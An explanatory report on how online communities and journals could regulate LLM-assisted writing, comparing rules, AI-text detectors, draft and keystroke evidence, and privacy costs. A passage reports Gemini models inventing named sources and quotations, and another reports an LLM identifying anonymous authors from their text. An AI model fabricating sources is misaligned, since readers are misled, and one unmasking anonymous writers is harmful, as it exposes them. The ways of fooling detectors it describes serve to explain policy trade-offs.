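False accusations can also force people to reveal a disability. An autistic writer wrongly accused of using ChatGPT may feel that the only convincing way to keep a post that broke no rule is to explain publicly that they write formally because they are autistic.

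Communities could avoid most of these problems by allowing everyone certain kinds of help. If anyone may use an LLM to clean up dictation or correct spelling, nobody has to explain why they need it. People who generate whole posts could falsely claim to have used only the permitted help, but they could just as easily claim to be dyslexic, and moderators would have no better way to check.

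## Where rules could draw the line as models improve

A community that lets everyone use an LLM for some kinds of help still has to decide which kinds. Existing rules are least clear about translation and rewriting, the uses that people with weak English need most.

### One post under ten rules

Suppose a Turkish engineer notices that a popular program for monitoring bridges raises false alarms in cold weather, and wants to post about it. The engineer could write a draft in English and have an LLM correct its spelling, edit it lightly or rewrite it. They could also write in Turkish and ask for a translation, give the LLM a page of notes to turn into sentences, or give it only the one-sentence idea and let it generate the rest.

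The table shows how ten rules would treat each use, assuming the topic suits the site and the engineer is an established member. If a rule is ambiguous, the table shows the more likely reading followed by a question mark, or "Unclear" if neither reading is obviously better.

| Rule | Spelling | Translation | Light editing | Rewriting | Drafting from notes | Full generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
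| Stack Overflow | No? | No | No | No | No | No |
| English Wikipedia articles | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Julia forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No | No |
| OpenStreetMap forum | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Unclear | No? | No |
| Hacker News comments | No? | No? | No | No | No | No |
| Subreddit with only "No AI-generated content" | Yes? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No? | No |
| LessWrong posts | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Marked block | Marked block | Marked block |
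| EA Forum posts | Yes | Label? | Yes | Label | Label | Label |
| *Science* journals | Yes | Declare | Yes | Unclear | Declare | Declare? |
| arXiv | Yes | Declare? | Yes | Declare? | Declare | Declare |

Translation and rewriting account for half of the 20 unclear entries. Wikipedia's "No" for translation applies only because the engineer's draft is unpublished.

All ten rules treat drafting from notes much like full generation. An engineer who recorded every alarm for a winter and gave the LLM three pages of measurements faces much the same restrictions as someone who typed a one-sentence prompt.

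Many texts also combine several of these uses. *SnapJudge*, a paper about detecting AI text, used Claude in three ways. Claude polished the authors' first drafts of most of the main text, translated some passages they had written in Chinese, and drafted most of the appendix. The authors then revised the results. A single label for the whole paper would describe some of these passages badly.

### Who supplied the words and who supplied the ideas

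Most bans depend on who chose the words. The engineer fails this test by having a Turkish draft translated, even though every thought in it is their own. Someone can pass it by asking an LLM what to say and then saying it in their own words. A rule about wording would also accept all 50 stories from an experiment described in *IdeaLens* (2026), which 17 people wrote from outlines of an OpenAI model's stories without seeing the model's versions.

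Software can now assess who wrote a text's prose separately from who came up with its ideas, meaning what the text claims or describes and how it is organised. Desai and colleagues gave LLMs a text and asked them both questions. The table shows how often two LLMs and the specialised IdeaLens detector correctly identified who came up with the ideas.

| Source of the text | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon | IdeaLens |
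|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, human prose | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 99.3% | 98.0% | 93.4% |
| AI ideas, human prose | 98.0% | 30.0% | 68.0% |
| AI ideas, AI prose | 89.2% | 90.6% | 83.8% |

A rule about ideas would therefore suit the engineer much better than a rule about words. But the second row includes human drafts that an LLM only polished, some very lightly, so it doesn't show how well the models would judge a post drafted from brief notes. The texts in the full collection also averaged about 750 words, far longer than most comments.

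The models associated precise factual and technical detail with human ideas, and an explicitly stated moral with AI ideas. A test based on these features could unfairly fail a beginner with a general question, and a cheat could ask the LLM to add technical detail to pass. It is also hard to say who had an idea that emerged from a long conversation with an LLM.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026) proposes a measure that avoids a yes-or-no answer. It is the share of the output's information that comes from the person's input:

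*C* = *I*(*x*; *y*) / *I*(*y*)

Here *x* is the input and *y* the output. *I*(*y*) is the amount of information in the output, and *I*(*x*; *y*) is the part that the input provides. Suppose a language model needs 2,000 bits to encode the engineer's finished post, but only 500 when given the Turkish draft. The draft provides 1,500 of the 2,000 bits, so *C* is 75%. A one-sentence instruction might provide 5%. Unlike the edit ratio, this measure should treat a faithful translation as mostly the writer's own work. But someone has to supply the input, and a dishonest writer could supply notes that an LLM wrote.

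*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) questions what readers would learn about a text's reasoning even if software attributed every sentence correctly. In one of its trials, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. The trials are too few to give an error rate, but they are a reason not to accuse someone over a single highlighted sentence.

### Measuring how much an LLM changed

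A rule could instead limit how much an LLM may change. Moderators rarely have the original draft for comparison, so Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, trained a detector to estimate the amount of LLM editing from the finished text alone. Most of them worked at Pangram, which later built the method into its commercial detector. The publishing platform Substack now uses Pangram, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026).

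To train EditLens, they had LLMs edit human texts according to a wide range of instructions and measured the difference between each original and its edited version. One of their two measures counts the phrases in the edited version that closely match a phrase in the original:

change = 1 − (matching phrases / all phrases in the edited version)

The change is measured as the share of phrases without a match, so if 80 of 100 phrases have a match, the change is 0.2. A match can be a phrase with a similar meaning, so replacing "big" with "large" need not count as a change. Thai and colleagues trained the detector to predict this number without seeing the original. They treated the smallest changes, such as an added comma, as fully human. When they tested the detector on edits by the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it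 more detailed" produced the highest.

Earlier detectors could hardly tell light editing from heavy editing. For *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had LLMs polish 300 human texts to different degrees. One detector flagged 47.7% of the texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. *SnapJudge* tested a version of EditLens on this collection and found that it separated the degrees of polishing much better.

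| Polishing requested | Share flagged by EditLens |
|---|---|
| Extremely minor | 7.8% |
| Minor | 12.9% |
| Slightly major | 45.6% |
| Major | 65.1% |

If a forum allowed minor polishing, banned major polishing and acted on every flag, it would wrongly accuse about 13 of every 100 members who followed the rule and miss about 35 of every 100 who broke it. Some of these errors may occur because LLMs don't always change a text as much or as little as the user asks.

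A single score can also hide the difference between correcting a text and replacing part of it. *MixDetect* therefore measures the share of words that an LLM edited, *Q*, separately from the average size of those edits, *M*, and multiplies them to get the overall score, *S* = *QM*. If an LLM makes small corrections to 40% of the engineer's words, with an average size of 0.3, the score is 0.12. If it instead adds a paragraph that makes up 12% of the post, and each new word counts as 1, the score is also 0.12. A forum that wants to allow the corrections but not the added paragraph needs both *Q* and *M*.

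A human editor's changes barely affect this score. In one test, drafts averaged 0.011 before and after human revision, while AI-edited versions averaged 0.594. People who can pay an editor would therefore pass a test that people who rely on an LLM might fail. Fluent writers can also lower the score of generated text by revising it. In one collection, 96.8% of AI texts scored lower on the main version of MixDetect after professional writers edited them.

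Software that disguises AI text can also get around detectors, but not reliably. Karr and colleagues found that high Pangram scores largely disappeared when the text was disguised. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that Pangram still classed 92.8% of disguised AI-generated reviews as AI or mixed. Disguising reviews that a person had written and an LLM had polished made an "AI" verdict more likely. A non-native writer who tries to hide permitted help could therefore attract more suspicion.

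Saha and colleagues examined whether conferences could enforce rules that let reviewers of scientific papers use an LLM to polish a review but not to supply its content. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero classed 3.1% and 3.4% of polished human reviews as fully AI-generated, and rates for LLM-translated reviews were similar. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 false accusations if every reviewer used an LLM for polishing. Saha and colleagues conclude that such rules are unenforceable, which is right if a flag leads directly to punishment. A moderator who responds to a flag by asking for the original draft could tolerate a higher error rate.

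Later detectors have reduced this error. On the same collection of reviews, the three-way version of SnapJudge classed at most 0.4% of the polished reviews as generated, while correctly classing at least 96.5% of those an LLM had written. But on arXiv papers, related detectors classed at most 1.1% of passages in any month as polished and up to 31.1% as generated. The developers suggest that people now use LLMs for much more than polishing. Another possibility is that a single round of polishing in an experiment doesn't resemble an author's weeks of back-and-forth with an LLM.

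In a long text, a rule can reduce the risk of a false accusation by acting only when several passages are flagged. In 2026 one track of the machine learning conference NeurIPS rejected 178 papers because Pangram had flagged a large share of their passages. If each polished passage has a 3% chance of a false flag, the chance that a ten-passage paper gets at least five is about five in a million. This assumes that the errors are independent, and Saha and colleagues warn that an author's style could cause the same error throughout a paper. A three-sentence comment has only one passage, so requiring several flags can't protect most forum members.

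### Whether the meaning survived and the author can defend it

A rule could allow any wording as long as the LLM kept the writer's meaning. To check this, a moderator needs the original and someone who can read it. A large site can easily find a Turkish speaker, but someone who writes in Tigrinya might wait a long time for a reader. A second LLM could list the differences between the versions, although it might misread the original too.

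People with the weakest English could fail this test unfairly. If the engineer's draft reads "alarm comes when cold is not real", an LLM has to guess whether the alarm or the cold is not real. A moderator who reads the sentence the other way may conclude that the LLM changed its meaning. The test is also easy to cheat, because an LLM can write the Turkish "original" too.

Writers can reduce the risk that an LLM will change their content by telling it to add nothing. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs sometimes added new content to a review when they were not told to preserve the existing content. Detectors also flagged these reviews as AI more often, so the same instruction helps writers avoid being flagged.

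Moderators could also test whether the author can defend every claim. This fits rules that hold authors responsible for what they submit, such as arXiv's. It also addresses a complaint in *I want your own words* (2026), a software developer's blog post, that when a report comes from an LLM, it is unclear whether the sender understood it well enough to answer questions. Moderators could ask the engineer which sensors failed, at what temperature, and how they know the alarms were false.

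The engineer may know all this but need an hour to explain it in English, and someone who types with their eyes would need longer, so neither should face a short deadline. A person can also honestly report that a program crashed without being able to explain why.

An LLM can answer follow-up questions too, so this test will become easier to cheat on as models improve. It works best when the answer requires something only the author has, such as the log file from the night of the alarm. Gwern suggests a minimum standard that doesn't require questioning anyone. Authors must check that references exist and support the text, and writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. The engineer would easily meet this standard after an evening's work on a draft, however much the LLM then changed, but only the author knows how much effort went into a post.

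### Drafts, typing records and privacy

Showing a draft is the simplest way for the engineer to prove what they contributed. It would distinguish translation from generation, which the English text alone may not do. Some honest writers will have no draft to show, because they dictated, worked directly in a chat window or deleted it, so a missing draft is weak evidence against a writer. An existing draft is only moderate evidence in a writer's favour, because a dishonest writer can ask an LLM for a clumsy first version.

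More detailed records are harder to fake. *IRIS* (2026) describes a tool that logs a writer's keystrokes and turns them into a version history the writer can explore. It is meant to help people reflect on their own writing, but a similar history could show a moderator when each paragraph appeared and how it changed. Someone could still fake the history by slowly retyping a generated text and adding a few invented corrections.

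Such records can reveal information about a writer's health as well as who wrote the text. Typing patterns can reveal fatigue and neurological conditions, according to *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), and variation in the time between keystrokes is linked to the progression of early Parkinson's disease. A disabled writer could unintentionally disclose a diagnosis to a volunteer moderator.

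The paper's solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. A site would learn that the typing was consistent with human writing, but would not see the keystrokes. This protects privacy but doesn't help the engineer much, because they need to prove that a person wrote the Turkish and an LLM translated it, while this proof concerns whether a person composed the final text. People who dictate might not be able to produce the required typing record.

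Using a leading LLM as a detector also creates a privacy risk. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could, from the text alone, name the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. It also named the reviewers behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. A moderator who asks whether a text is AI-generated could find out who wrote it with one more question. People who post anonymously about an illness or an employer have good reason to object to such checks.

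For the engineer, keeping the Turkish draft and showing it only if someone asks would reveal far less than a typing record.

### Which objections better models weaken

Some objections to LLM text depend on what today's models do badly, while others would apply even to a perfect model. The table shows which kind each objection is and whether it applies to a faithful translation of the engineer's own post.

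| Objection | Effect of better models | Does it apply to a faithful translation? |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are wrong | Weakens it | Only if the engineer was wrong |
| The style is poor | Should weaken it | Yes, if the translation reads badly |
| The text takes too long to read | Little effect so far | No more than to the original |
| The poster may not understand it | No effect | No |
| It contains false testimony | Weakens it for edited text, not for generated text | No |
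| Readers could ask an LLM themselves | Strengthens it | No |
| Readers want to talk with people | No effect | No, unless they object to any AI wording |

The objection about wrong answers has weakened most. SnapJudge describes LLMs going from solving school mathematics to tackling long-standing open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to that problem in September 2026. Success in mathematics doesn't show how often LLMs get everyday forum questions wrong, but a rule that assumes an LLM's answer is probably wrong now needs new evidence.

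Even a better model lacks information that only the writer has. Desai and colleagues gave 34 models the topic and length of a news article and had each write its own version. According to the LLMs that analysed the results, Google's Gemini models invented named sources and quotations, while OpenAI's tended to point out missing information. The task makes invention likely, but so does asking an LLM to expand a one-sentence idea about false alarms into 500 words, which may then include a temperature that nobody measured.

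The objection about false testimony therefore still applies to generated text, but it weakens for translated or edited text as models improve and make fewer unrequested changes.

Software can also still detect AI style. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. When a text came from an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the company in 98% of cases. But a detector can't replace a check on quality. SnapJudge's detectors caught AI-written proofs almost as often when another model had judged them correct as when it had judged them incorrect, and they did not flag human proofs merely because they contained errors.

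Models could become more accurate without becoming easier to read. Desai and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which the leading models shared a dense style that people found harder to read. *I want your own words* criticizes LLMs for writing far too much. Users can ask for shorter text, but they have little reason to when LLMs make long posts easier to produce. A length limit would reduce the effort of reading more directly than a ban on AI.

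Better models make some generated posts more redundant. Gwern argues that a member who pastes in an LLM's answer adds nothing if readers can get an equally good one from their own LLM. This doesn't apply to the engineer, because readers couldn't learn about the false alarms from an LLM unless someone had reported them first.

Readers' wish to talk with people doesn't depend on how good AI writing is, but a translated message from a person can still satisfy it. Some readers also want the person's own phrasing, and for them even a perfect translation loses something. That preference is reasonable in a small group of friends, but enforcing it on an international forum that accepts posts only in English would exclude people who need translation to take part.

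### The case for judging quality alone

A site could judge posts only by their content and ignore how they were written. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* argues that an insightful comment is just as insightful if an LLM helped to write it, and that dismissing it because of its origin is a fallacy. People already use spell-checkers and search engines and ask friends to proofread, so drawing the line at AI editing is arbitrary. The real problem, on this view, is shallow or generic posting, which sites can forbid directly. Non-native writers would benefit because readers would judge their ideas instead of their English.

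The argument is strongest when readers can check a post. If the engineer includes a setting that stops the false alarms, other users can try it, and it doesn't matter who worded the instructions. *I want your own words* also acknowledges the appeal of this argument. An LLM-written bug report is unpleasant to read, but something is broken, and the developer wants to fix it for everyone.

*Opposing the Ban* also says that nobody can reliably tell a lightly polished comment from a naturally well-written one. This is still largely true of light editing, but no longer of long, fully generated texts, so it supports permitting light editing more than it supports abandoning every rule about a text's origin.

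Judging the quality of posts takes work, as Stack Overflow's moderators found in 2022. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Moderators could use LLMs to check claims, though an LLM can't verify firsthand observations, such as what an engineer saw on a bridge.

Judging quality can also be unfair to non-native writers. If readers treat polished English as a sign of good thinking, people who write without an LLM will be judged less favorably than those who use one. A quality rule helps these writers only if moderators judge the content and overlook clumsy sentences.

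How well it works to judge posts by their content, rather than by how they were written, depends on what a site is for. A site that collects programming answers could accept correct generated ones and lose little except novelty. A discussion forum that did the same might fill with sensible comments from accounts whose owners never read the replies. The forum could limit how many posts a new member makes in a day, which would slow those accounts without requiring moderators to judge how anyone wrote a post.
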